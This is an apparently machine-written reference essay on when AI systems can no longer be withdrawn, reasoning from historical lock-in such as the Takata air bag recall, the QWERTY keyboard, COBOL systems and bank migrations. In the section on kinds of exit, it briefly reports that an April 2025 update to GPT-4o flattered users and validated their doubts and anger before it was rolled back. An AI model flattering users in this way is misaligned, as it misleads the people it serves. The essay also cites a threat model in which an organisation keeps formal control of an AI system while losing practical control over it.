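# Historical technological lock-in as a guide to when AI can no longer be withdrawn

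## What makes withdrawing a technology a live option?

Technological lock-in occurs when users keep a technology even though a better alternative exists, because switching costs too much or requires coordination. Since the 1980s, economists have explained much of it by path dependence, in which the order of early events determines which technology becomes dominant. A common example of lock-in is the continued use of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, by banks and government offices. But governments and industries have withdrawn other technologies that millions of people relied on.

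*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a regulators' survey which found that around three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI by late 2024. If a government or company concluded that an AI system was too dangerous to keep, it would usually be physically possible to switch it off. It is much less clear whether withdrawal would be a live option, meaning that those in charge could carry it out and would accept the consequences. Older technologies can help answer that, but only if the terms used to compare them with AI mean the same thing for a mainframe as for a language model.

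### Four terms and a recalled air bag

The Takata air bag recall, the largest auto safety recall in American history, is an everyday example. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant in these air bags can burn too fast, making the inflator explode in a crash and throw metal at the people in the car. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts about 67 million recalled air bags and has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States.

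Dependence is the share of an activity's output that would stop or degrade if the technology disappeared today, so it varies with the activity. A car drives well without an air bag, so dependence is close to zero for driving, but it is total for the protection an air bag gives in a crash. NHTSA tells owners that a disabled air bag has a 100 percent chance of failing to protect anyone. The survey figure for British finance measures adoption, meaning how many firms use AI, but not how much of their work would stop without it.

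Replacement time is the time needed to restore the activity to an acceptable level by other means. In the Takata air bag recall, NHTSA sorted the affected vehicles into twelve priority groups. Carmakers had to have enough parts for the riskiest group by the end of March 2016 and for the last by the end of September 2020, so the supply deadlines alone spanned four and a half years. Fitting the parts took longer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Accelerates Replacements of Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2016) reports that carmakers had repaired some 12.5 million of the 46 million inflators then under recall by early December 2016.

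How long a replacement takes depends on what level of completion counts as "acceptable". According to NHTSA's *Honda Upgrades Takata Alpha Recall to “Do Not Drive” Warning*, by 2023 Honda had replaced or accounted for more than 99 percent of its most dangerous inflators, but about 8,200 cars on the road still had them. Honda had first recalled those models between 2008 and 2011. Requiring 100 percent completion instead of 99 would give a much longer replacement time for the same recall.

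Tolerable interruption is how long users can go without the activity before the harm becomes unacceptable. A commuter whose car is being repaired might manage for a few days, or a few weeks with a loaner. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, makes each one set an "impact tolerance" for every important service. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption, which must include a measure of time, and gives the example of a service whose absence would threaten financial stability after five days. Banks must assume that the disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability.

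Shelby points out, however, that an AI model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get steadily worse. A bank's credit-scoring model might deteriorate this way for months without any downtime. A tolerance for such a system therefore needs to set a minimum quality as well as a maximum outage in hours.

Warning time is the time between the decision to withdraw a technology and the date by which it must be out of use. Most owners of cars with Takata airbags in effect had years, since they could keep driving until replacement parts arrived, but owners of the riskiest cars had no warning time.

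### Three kinds of exit

People use "withdrawal" for at least three things. The mildest is version rollback, a return to an earlier version of the same system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and found within days that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the update on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday, which took around 24 hours. The rollback could be that quick because the replacement already existed and one company controlled it.

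Supplier substitution means replacing one provider's system with another of the same kind. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude concerned one supplier's product, not AI as such. The difficulty of substitution depends largely on the user's earlier choices. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends converting every model's output into a common format before it reaches command software, and keeping rules such as authorisation thresholds out of the vendor's prompts and safety layers. It uses "replaceability" to cover both switching to another model and continuing in a degraded mode without one. Switching requires a rival supplier with spare capacity, while a degraded mode requires a fallback, meaning a ready means of carrying on without the technology.

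Class withdrawal means giving up a whole kind of technology without replacing it with a similar system. For air bags, it would have meant cars without any, and NHTSA advised owners against going without them even temporarily. The recall is good evidence of how fast an industry can replace one inflator with another, but it is no evidence of how long it would take to protect drivers by some other means.

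With AI too, evidence that an easier form of withdrawal is possible does not show that a harder one is. If a company rolls back to its old model within a day, that shows it kept the model, but it is little evidence that a competitor could have taken over the traffic. An office that changes supplier smoothly may still have staff who cannot do the work unaided. The hazard also matters, because returning to an older version fixes only faults that the older version lacks, and changing supplier does not remove a danger common to all systems of a kind. Evidence about a harder withdrawal does apply to an easier one, since an office that can manage without any AI can also manage without a particular vendor.

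Even switching to a rival model becomes harder when many firms build on the same few models. Shelby notes that none of these firms can see this shared dependence from its own position. Each may have a sound plan to move to a rival, but the rival might not have the capacity to serve them all if they had to move in the same week.

### Possible, affordable, acceptable

Withdrawing a technology can be physically possible without being a live option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but no workable alternative to it. The organisation keeps formal control while its practical control weakens. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make stopping easier.

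Withdrawing a technology can be technically possible but too expensive to be a live option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm deciding when to install AI, and gives each installation a number between 0 and 1 for the share of later progress it can capture without new sunk costs. A low number means that even if the software can be upgraded, re-engineering it, changing vendors and redesigning people's work would use up most of the gain. The paper is about upgrading, but the same expenses are also an obstacle to withdrawing AI.

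Withdrawal must also be politically acceptable, and covering people's costs does not always make it so. Although the Takata airbag repair was free to owners, NHTSA's completion figures include categories for people who never responded or who refused. A regulator facing millions of such people has to decide whether to compel them, and may well decide not to.

### A working model

The following rule is this reference's own working model, meant for sorting cases, and has no standing as an established result. An activity can be kept going through a withdrawal if

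replacement time ≤ warning time + tolerable interruption.

The activity here is travel by car. If NHTSA had ordered every affected car off the road in the spring of 2016 until it was repaired, warning time would have been zero and replacement time more than four years for the last groups. No country would tolerate tens of millions of idle cars for that long, so the rule fails by years. The rule holds comfortably for the 8,200 Hondas and Acuras in 2023, because parts were in stock and owners could have a free loaner in the meantime.

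Warning time helps only if people use it to work on a replacement. If they start a year after the announcement, that year adds to the time needed to replace the technology.

The rule resembles one that cryptographers use. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a powerful quantum computer could solve. In *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, gives organisations a test of whether they will change their encryption in time. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to quantum-safe tools, and z the years until the quantum threat arrives. Confidentiality holds only if x + y < z, because an eavesdropper can record a message now and decrypt it later. A message sent on the last day of the old system, y years from now, must stay secret for another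 x years, so if x + y > z, it is already too late to protect some of the data. If data must stay secret for five years and the threat is fifteen years away, the organisation has less than ten years to migrate.

Mosca's condition can be rearranged as y < z − x. Both rules compare the time replacement takes with the time available, but secrecy shortens the time available and tolerance lengthens it. Defenders don't choose when a quantum computer arrives, whereas the authority that orders a withdrawal can often choose the warning time.

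Work on Mosca's inequality also suggests how such rules can be useful. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies a version of it to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. A migration begun in 2026 would finish around 2029 to 2031, before even an early quantum computer arrived in 2035. The migration failed in only one modelled case, which combined an early quantum computer with a start delayed to about 2033. The binding constraint was getting the networks to agree to begin, not technical capacity.

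Migration times also vary so much between users that a single timeline would be wrong for most of them. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts migration at between a few months and two years for payment data in the cloud, but embedded and industrial equipment has life cycles of 10 to more than 20 years.

### What an immediate stop costs

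*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes Mosca's inequality as a feasibility constraint, so the inequality gives only a yes or a no. The working model has the same limitation. Neither measures how bad the shortfall would be when the answer is no.

For an immediate stop, with replacement arriving in a straight line, a rough figure is

loss = d × (1 − f) × R / 2,

where d is dependence, f the part of the lost output that other means can replace at once, and R the replacement time, here counted to full recovery. On the first day output falls by d × (1 − f). The gap then closes evenly over R, so on average it is half its starting size. On a graph the loss is the area of a triangle. Disaster researchers have used this "resilience triangle" since 2003, and Zobel (2010), in *Comparative Visualization of Predicted Disaster Resilience*, works with the same straight-line version.

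Two invented cases show how much the loss can vary. With d = 0.3, f = 0.5 and R = 12 months, output drops by 15 percent at first, and the total loss is 0.15 × 12 / 2 = 0.9 months of normal output. With d = 0.9, f = 0 and R = 60 months, output drops by 90 percent at first, and the total loss is 0.9 × 60 / 2 = 27 months. The second loss is thirty times the first because the initial drop is six times as large and replacement takes five times as long.

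Zobel warns that triangles of equal area can describe very different situations, and the single number hides this difference. If output drops 90 percent and recovers in two months, the loss is also 0.9 months of output. A hospital would care which of the two it suffered, though a publisher might not.

The straight line is also a simplifying assumption. If factories delivered nothing for the full five years, the loss in the second case would be 54 months instead of 27.

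### Stopping at once or in phases

A phased exit can avoid most of this loss, because each part of the old technology keeps running until something can take its place. But people stay exposed to the hazard throughout the replacement, which takes five years in the second case.

The working model allows a crude comparison between a phased exit and an immediate stop. Suppose that the technology does harm worth a share h of a month's output each month it stays on, and that a phased exit has no other cost. The harm over the replacement time is then h × R. An immediate stop is better if h is greater than d × (1 − f) / 2, which is 0.075 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Replacement time doesn't affect the choice, because the harm from a phased exit and the loss from an immediate stop both grow in proportion to it. If exposure shrinks steadily as the replacement proceeds, the break-even points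 double. The comparison is of little use for a hazard that is hard to price, such as a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

After the Takata air bag recall, NHTSA had to decide which cars owners could keep driving until they were repaired. Most could stay on the road, because the vast majority of the recalled air bags would still work as intended in a crash. Some carmakers fitted new copies of the same faulty design as a stopgap, since a new inflator is less likely to explode than an old one. But NHTSA's *New Test Data on Subset of Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2016) told owners of certain 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras not to drive them except straight to a dealer, because as many as half of these cars' inflators had ruptured in laboratory tests. About 313,000 of the cars were still unrepaired.

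Drivers in both groups depended equally on their air bags, but the chance of an explosion differed, and that changed how much inconvenience the agency thought worth imposing. Because the acceptable loss depends on how bad the hazard is, a measure of dependence cannot by itself show when withdrawal stops being a live option.

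## Why do technologies become hard to leave?

A technology becomes harder to leave as it spreads, usually before anyone has thought about withdrawing it. Economists began to model this process in the 1980s, and their favourite example was the typewriter keyboard.

### How typists kept QWERTY in place

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still used the QWERTY layout when nothing in their engineering required it. The layout goes back to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed if a typist hit their keys in quick succession, so Sholes kept rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The gun manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout.

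QWERTY had only a small lead at first. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other inventors had already found ways to build a typewriter without the mechanism that jammed. Some of these competing machines were sold with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

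David explains QWERTY's persistence through touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and suited Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Typists who memorized a layout could use that skill only on machines with the same layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn it. This is an early case of a network effect, the gain each user gets from other people using the same technology.

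Changing layouts was also much harder for trained typists, who had to learn again from scratch, than for manufacturers, who could cheaply fit a different keyboard. Makers of rival machines therefore began offering QWERTY. Typists' training held the layout in place. That training is part of the installed base (the equipment, software and trained people already committed to a technology), but it is easy to miss when counting machines.

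Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David points out that the US Navy did try it during the war. He reports that in the Navy's experiments, retraining typists on a layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Other economists later attacked that claim and the idea that QWERTY was a mistake.

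### Arthur's model of adoption

W. Brian Arthur modeled this kind of history mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became one of the standard works on path dependence.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each must pick A or B and then keep it. Half are "R" adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are "S" adopters, who prefer B. Everyone also gets more from a technology if more people have already chosen it, for instance because experience has improved it.

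| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the value each earlier adopter adds. The natural preferences mean that aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS.

An S adopter gives up on B and takes A when

aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB.

Collecting the adopters on one side and dividing by s gives

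nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

The right-hand side is the strength of the S adopter's preference for B, divided by the value of one earlier adopter. Once A's lead passes that number, S adopters choose A. R adopters were already choosing A, so every newcomer now adds to its lead, which can never close. By the same reasoning, everyone chooses B once nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r.

Suppose an S adopter values A at 5 and B at 8, an R adopter values A at 10 and B at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A then takes the whole market once it leads by more than (8 − 5) / 0.1 = 30 adopters, and B does once it leads by more than (10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead, both thresholds would halve.

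Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each arrival. A wins if it gets 31 adopters ahead before B gets 41 ahead, and its chance of doing so from an even start is 41/72, or about 57 percent. Adopters in this example value A at 7.5 and B at 7 on average, so the market settles on the less valued technology about 43 percent of the time.

The thresholds are differences in the number of adopters, not in market share, so market share may give little warning of lock-in. With these figures, the random phase lasts 31 × 41 = 1,271 arrivals on average. If A crossed its threshold at that point, it would have 651 adopters to B's 620, or about 51 percent of the market. Every later adopter would choose A, although the market would still look evenly divided.

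Arthur also used the model to show why timing matters for policy. When A is 31 adopters ahead, an S adopter gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy for B of just over 0.1 would change the decision. When A is 1,000 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 97. Arthur therefore advised governments that clearly favoured one technology to act at the start. Keeping two technologies in balance is much harder, because a small subsidy does not help the one that is behind and a large subsidy can drive out the leader.

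These results depend on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. Arthur notes that if they level off, both technologies can survive.

### From adoption to exit

In Arthur's model, users never leave the technology they chose. Newcomers stop choosing B when the gap reaches 30, but that number doesn't measure what existing users of A would lose if A disappeared.

A small extension, which is not in Arthur's paper, shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Let existing users benefit from later adopters too, and let an S adopter who has A change to B at a switching cost c, meaning the money, time and risk involved in moving. That person will leave A only if

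nA − nB < (bS − aS − c) / s.

With the earlier figures and a switching cost of 5, the right-hand side is (8 − 5 − 5) / 0.1 = −20. A first-time S adopter will take B unless A is more than 30 ahead, but one who already has A will stay until B is more than 20 ahead. The switching cost moves the threshold by c / s, or 50 adopters. Adoption figures alone therefore cannot determine an exit threshold, because two technologies with the same number of users can have very different switching costs.

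Even the extended model assumes that B is available, so it describes switching suppliers reasonably well but describes withdrawing a whole class of technology poorly.

Arthur thought that none of his formal models fitted the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology for good reasons and conditions then change. By that time users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to the technology, so better alternatives cannot get started. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the American colour television system. Chance plays little part in such cases, and the difficulty of leaving comes almost entirely from what people have built around the technology.

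### Waiting for someone else to move

Users may also stay put because each is waiting for the others. In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could remain on an old standard when every firm would prefer a new one. It won't if the firms know they all prefer the new standard, since each can count on the rest to follow. But it can if they are unsure of each other's preferences. A firm that is mildly in favour will join a move that has already begun but won't risk starting one, so if every firm is mildly in favour, the industry stays on the old standard.

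An invented example with two firms shows the size of the risk. Each earns 5 if both stay on the old standard and 7 if both move, but a firm that moves alone earns 2. If p is the chance that the other firm follows, moving first pays only when

7p + 2(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above 0.6. Two firms that each give the other a 50 percent chance of following will both stay where they are and forgo a gain of 2 each.

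Railways face a coordination problem with track gauge, the distance between the rails. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. The internet's slow move to IPv6, its newer addressing system, is also partly a coordination failure.

A government order can solve this problem because it assures each user that the others must move as well. But it doesn't remove the need to retrain typists or widen tunnels. So when users don't leave a technology voluntarily, it helps to know whether they doubt that others will move or would face high costs even if everyone moved together. Only the second reason is much evidence against a compulsory withdrawal.

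### Institutions with a stake in the system

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, the historian Thomas Hughes described how large technical systems acquire momentum as they grow. A system gathers companies, engineers, training courses and regulators around it, and many of them come to depend on its survival. Hughes thought that society could shape a young system fairly easily, but that systems did more to shape society as they matured.

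Nuclear power has a similar history. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, largely to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. Light water had a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power emerged. It was entrenched by the time other designs were ready, though Cowan treats it as inferior to some of those designs.

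Arthur's adopters can only choose between A and B, but the organisations in Hughes's account can also lobby, sue and write the rules. They may therefore block a withdrawal that users could manage. They can lose this power, though. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, gives the example of American telecommunications, where microwave transmission undermined the existing system of regulation from the 1950s onwards and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T, the dominant telephone company.

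### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this literature, beginning with its standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. Their 1990 paper, *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. According to the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?*, they judged the Navy study badly flawed and noted that Dvorak himself had apparently supervised it. An Economist article on the Independent Institute's website adds that QWERTY happens to make typists alternate hands often, which helps speed.

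Their broader argument is that "path dependence" covers three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), sort them by degree:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- Second-degree path dependence means that a choice turns out badly, though nobody could have known at the time. People regret it and find it costly to change, but it was not an error given what they knew.
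- Third-degree path dependence means that people ended up with a worse outcome when a better one was known and feasible. Only this kind involves an avoidable mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless and unforeseeable lock-in are very common. They think avoidable lock-in is rare, because anyone who can see a better path has a reason to pay for the move. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B would be better for everyone once more than thirty people had it. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after. But an owner of B who expected a large market could pay early adopters a little over 6 to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Avoidable lock-in therefore requires someone to know that B is better and still fail to profit from that knowledge.

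Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the market almost to itself until the rival VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977. VHS machines cost about the same but could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Their evidence suggests that VHS overcame Betamax's lead because buyers wanted longer recordings, though others had described VHS as a worse product that won by luck.

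This is good evidence that an early lead in adoption can be overcome. It is weaker evidence about exit, because VHS could win by attracting first-time buyers, and nobody had to take away the Betamax machines already in people's homes. The mechanism also needs an owner who profits from the alternative and so has a reason to pay for the move. Such an owner exists when one supplier's product replaces another's, but there may be none when a government gives up a whole class of technology because it is dangerous.

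### David's reply

David answered that his critics had defined avoidable lock-in so narrowly that examples were bound to be rare. Under their definition, it exists only if everyone could gain from switching after paying every cost of arranging the switch, including negotiation. Rational people would never stay in such a position for long. David uses "lock-in" more broadly, to mean a stable state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock, whether that state is good, bad or no worse than the alternatives.

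The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this test circular. It shows what pays for one firm given everything that has already happened, while David was asking whether a different early choice would have been better for everyone. He also argued that where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to presume that markets pick the best option, so those who think the market did should have to prove it.

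David's most useful point for thinking about withdrawal is that people usually patch a bad technology rather than put up with it, and at each stage another patch tends to look cheaper than starting again. His example is the millennium bug, a fault in older software that stored years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. McCloskey thought that was small relative to the world economy. David counted it as part of the cost of earlier choices, which an assessment would miss if it looked only at how well the software worked after the repairs.

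Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard itself, since David's replies brought no new typing data and treated QWERTY as an illustration. But the dispute is mostly about whether people chose badly, and a technology can be hard to leave either way. If retraining costs more than it gains, as the Economist article argued, then staying with QWERTY is efficient, and a government trying to abolish it would face the same cost. David adds that the cause of a system's poor state need not be what keeps it there. An accident of timing may have favoured QWERTY in the 1890s, but it would be hard to remove today because so many people type on it.

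In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment to test whether groups choosing between competing platforms would keep using an inferior one. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, they found no case of this and concluded that the problem was more a concern of theorists than a feature of real markets.

The experiment fairly challenges the idea that people easily get stuck waiting for each other, but it is less relevant to David's typists. Its participants hadn't spent years learning one platform or built a business around it, so they could switch as soon as they saw that the other was better. Outside the laboratory, people may agree that another option is better but have too much invested in their current one to switch.

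### Collingridge's dilemma

Many withdrawals begin with a harm that nobody foresaw, which is Liebowitz and Margolis's second-degree case. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) about this problem. His dilemma is that while a technology is new, people could control it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that controlling it is slow and expensive.

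The Takata air bags fit this pattern, because the danger emerged only after carmakers had installed the inflators in huge numbers. Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast such harms reliably, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would sometimes be wrong and to keep their decisions correctable. That means preferring technologies whose faults show up early and cost little to fix, and keeping alternatives in use so that there is something to switch to.

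In the working model, correctable decisions keep replacement time short, but they cost money even when nothing goes wrong. An organisation that maintains a second system, or trains staff in a method they seldom use, gives up some of the savings that made the new technology attractive. Arthur saw a similar trade-off for governments, which can pay to preserve less popular technologies but seldom know in advance which will be worth having.

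## Why are COBOL systems still running?

COBOL, short for Common Business Oriented Language, became a standard language for office computing soon after it appeared, and it still does a great deal of routine work. Fortune (2023) lists bank transfers, cash machines and payrolls among its uses, and reports that the US government has processed student aid applications on the same COBOL system since 1973. In 2020, more than half of American states relied on COBOL to pay unemployment benefits. The language can do anything a modern one can, but it remains in use because the systems that organisations wrote in it are difficult to replace, which is a case of high switching costs.

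### How much COBOL is there?

The most familiar figure for COBOL is 220 billion lines of code. It was already circulating when COBOL turned fifty in 2009. Coding Horror's blog post *COBOL* repeats it, along with a claim that COBOL made up about 80 percent of the world's actively used code. Writers often credit the figure to a later Reuters story, from April 2017, which also appeared as Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017).

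Older estimates of the amount of COBOL code are based on data from the mid-1990s, according to *Size of COBOL* (Vanson Bourne, 2022). Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, hired the research agency Vanson Bourne to produce a new estimate. The agency surveyed 1,104 people in 47 countries who knew about their organisations' COBOL. *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets* (Woodie, 2022) reported a result of 775 to 850 billion lines, compared with 200 to 300 billion in earlier estimates.

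Woodie took this as a sign that the amount of COBOL was growing. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference could come entirely from the change of method. The slides in Vanson Bourne's *How much COBOL is really out there?* (2024) also mention that the survey was open to anyone in the COBOL community, so heavy users may have been more likely to answer. The sponsor, Micro Focus, had a commercial interest too. According to Vanson Bourne's summary, it saw a chance to "own" the COBOL space. Fortune later gave a range of 220 to 800 billion lines from the software company OpenText, which had bought Micro Focus. The ends of that range appear to be the old and new estimates.

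Counts by single organisations are more reliable. Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* reports that the Bank of New York Mellon had 343 million lines of COBOL in 112,500 programs in 2012. About 640 organisations with that much COBOL would reach 220 billion lines, and about 2,260 would reach 775 billion. Both totals are possible, but the higher one would require many very large users.

The popular transaction figures have the same weakness. Increment attributes the claims that COBOL handles 95 percent of cash machine transactions and 80 percent of in-person ones to companies that make their money from COBOL systems. Even an accurate count of COBOL code would be a poor measure of dependence, because a line that runs once a year counts the same as one that runs with every payment.

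### Old systems and missed dates

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has followed many attempts to replace old systems. According to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes recent systems, so it overstates the cost of old code.

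In 2019 GAO looked at 65 ageing federal systems and picked the ten most in need of replacement. Brody reported for the news site ExecutiveGov that three of the ten agencies responsible had no documented plan. According to FedScoop, agencies had finished three of the ten projects by July 2025, and the remaining seven systems were 23 to 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run. At that pace the last seven would take another fourteen years, or longer if the agencies did the easiest ones first.

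GAO also examined 16 critical IT purchases, most of them meant to replace or modernise old systems, and found efforts running years behind schedule. Not all these systems use COBOL. The missed dates also combine slow replacement with postponed replacement. If an agency still has no plan after several years, the delay shows that it could put off replacement, but not how long replacement would take if the agency had to do it.

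### What makes replacement slow

The owner of an old system must work out what it does before replacing it. Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines of code in 2020, after fifty years of additions and repairs. Each change in the law had added rules, and where nobody had recorded them separately, the code was the only complete record.

A single COBOL program may well be easy to understand, even decades later. Moseley, a former bank programmer, told DW that the language is self-documenting and that he can pick up a forty-year-old program and see pretty much what its author was doing. But reading all of Wisconsin's COBOL code at 1,000 lines a day would take about 34 working years, and the reader would then have to find out which rules still mattered.

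The people who know these systems have often retired. When unemployment claims surged in 2020, several states looked for COBOL programmers. Some programmers came out of retirement to help, but there were still too few.

Links to other systems add to the work of replacing a COBOL system. A bank's central ledger exchanges data with its branches, cash machines, phone app and payment networks, and each connection must work with the new system from the first day. Running the old and new systems side by side is the usual way to avoid a risky switch, but GAO reported in 2013 that some states struggled to do this with their unemployment systems.

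Banks also can't stop operating while they replace their systems. TSB, a British bank, judged that losing its main IT suppliers for more than 24 hours would cause it serious harm. In the working model's terms, tolerable interruption is a day and replacement time is several years, so warning time has to be almost as long as replacement time.

### Two bank migrations

Commonwealth Bank of Australia and TSB, both large, willing and well funded, replaced the systems that held their customers' accounts, with very different results.

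| | Commonwealth Bank | TSB |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 14 million accounts, from the bank's own old systems | Services for 5.2 million customers, from another bank's platform |
| Planned duration | Four years | About two years |
| Actual duration | About five years, to 2013 | Two years and four months, then eight months of disruption |
| Money | A$580 million forecast, A$1.1 billion spent | £160 million a year in expected savings, £366 million lost through the failure |
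| Method | In stages | Mostly over one weekend |
| Result | Far fewer serious faults | Up to 1.9 million customers unable to bank online |

Commonwealth Bank (2008) announced its programme after two years of research. Its existing systems dated back more than 45 years. The bank chose a standard product from the German software company SAP, planned to move accounts in stages, and kept its newer internet and customer-service systems to reduce the risk.

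CBA's core banking project missed its budget and its deadline. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the bank added A$150 million in 2009 to cover two subsidiaries, then raised the total to A$1.1 billion. Even if the first increase counts as new scope, the final cost was about 50% over budget. The bank blamed complexity, but it had also added functions during the project.

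The overhaul's completion date depends on what counts as finished. CommBank's chief executive announced in 2012 that all deposit and transaction accounts had moved (iTnews, *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete*), but commercial lending had still not moved in March 2013 (iTnews, *CommBank IT services expenses rise to $627m*). By the bank's figures, the most serious incidents fell from 70 a year to fewer than seven. The team had 1,500 people, according to iStart's *CommBank claims legacy leapfrog, sets sights on mobile* (2013).

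TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and was renting Lloyds's platform, which it could keep using until 2024. An outside adviser recommended that TSB move to a copy of that platform run by a supplier. But the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected large savings from moving it onto a British version of Sabadell's own system, Proteo.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB set its timetable by working backwards from Sabadell's deadline of late 2017, although nobody in Britain had built even a new banking platform in under three years. In September 2017 TSB accepted that it would miss the date. It then announced, before its board had approved the new plan, that the move would take place in early 2018.

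The new platform used two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together, but as the work fell behind again, its IT staff informally agreed to a supplier's proposal to test only one, and didn't tell the board. The final test report arrived the day before the board considered whether to go ahead.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. All the data arrived correctly, but phone, online and branch services failed almost at once. According to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks. The Bank of England reported in a news release that normal service returned only in December and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and £48.65 million in fines. Finextra puts the total cost of the failure at £366 million.

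The bank could not go back, either. Twelve days before the new platform went live, TSB's board approved the formal notice giving up its right to a copy of the Lloyds platform, which it could otherwise have kept until March 2019. The old platform shut down very soon after the move. TSB was short of warning time only by choice, because its contract had six years left.

The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, put much of the blame on moving all customers at once. According to ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration*, the firm found that the board never properly discussed the choice. A single move is usually quickest and cheapest, but it exposes every customer to the same fault. TSB (2019) disputed parts of the report. It pointed out that it had moved cash machines, card payments and the mobile app earlier, and stressed that the two data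 centres, which should have been identical, were configured differently.

A later project at Commonwealth Bank partly supports TSB's view. The bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) describes how the bank moved its SAP system to the cloud. By then, the system handled 40 percent of payments in the Australian economy. After five dress rehearsals, the bank made the final switch in one go and was fully offline for only three hours. But TSB counted nine successful rehearsals and earlier partial moves, so rehearsing often was not enough. The more important difference may be whether the tests matched the system that customers would use.

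Two cases are too few to show how much migrating in stages matters, especially since Commonwealth Bank owned its old systems and TSB depended on Lloyds to cooperate. But they show that a large bank can leave a decades-old system if it is willing to spend about five years and a billion dollars. TSB's experience gives other banks a good reason to put off trying.

### What staying costs

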